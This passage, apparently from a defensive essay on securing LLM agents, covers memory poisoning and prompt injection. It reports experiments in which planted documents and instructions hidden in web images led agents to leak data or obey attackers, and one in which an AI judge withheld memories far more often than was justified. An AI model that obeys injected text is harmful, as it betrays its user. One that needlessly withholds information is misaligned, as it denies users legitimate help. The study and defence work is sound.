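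Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, found much smaller drawbacks. Four memory defences caused no detectable loss of accuracy on ordinary conversations, and together they added 4.5% to the amount of text the model processed. But the test treated every message as the user's own, so the check on where memories came from had nothing to block. Motwani's figures are therefore the better guide for an agent that reads outside mail.

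One of Bhowmik's defences used a model to judge each memory as the agent retrieved it. The defence withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and a blind audit found only 2 of 50 sampled decisions well justified.

### Who can clear a tainted memory

Removing the label makes a memory useful again, but somebody first has to decide that the memory is safe. The model that uses the memory can't make that decision, because the stranger's text may already influence that model.

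Ordinary code can approve a value with a narrow format, such as a meeting date, much as OpenSSH validates typed state, but it can't approve a free-text summary. A person can review the summary instead, but may miss problems when tired.

A separate model could also read it. In Leong's tests, two small models acting as judges never flagged the planted document. Three larger ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged it in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms on ten harmless documents. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one planted document, which nobody had adapted to fool the judges. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that no current technique can guarantee that a model will judge soundly when it has to read untrusted text to do so.

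An inspection can also miss an injection if it covers the wrong place. When Wang and colleagues hid instructions in web page images, the agent obeyed the attacker six times even though their check had found no planted rule in its memory.

### Restoring privileges in a new session

The surest way to avoid tainted memories is to load nothing from earlier sessions. Dongol's daily sessions, in which the agent gets its tools back each morning, are secure if they do this. But the agent also forgets everything useful, so Alice would have to explain who Bob is every morning.

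An agent that can't access its memories can still find the attacker's text again if it has access to the source. Leong removed the tool for recalling memories, which stopped the leak in eight of nine models running on local machines. But three other models, running on Amazon's cloud service, leaked in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs because they searched the company's documents and found the planted one again. GPT-5.1 leaked the same way in 74.7% of runs, and stopped only when Leong also removed the search tool.

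Restoring the agent's ability to send messages in a new session is therefore safe only if the session loads no tainted memory, and only until the agent next reads something untrusted. For the reply to Bob, Alice's runtime could start a session with her request and an address she typed herself, and leave yesterday's notes in storage. If the reply depends on one of those notes, the assistant can draft it with sending disabled, and Alice can approve the exact message and recipient.
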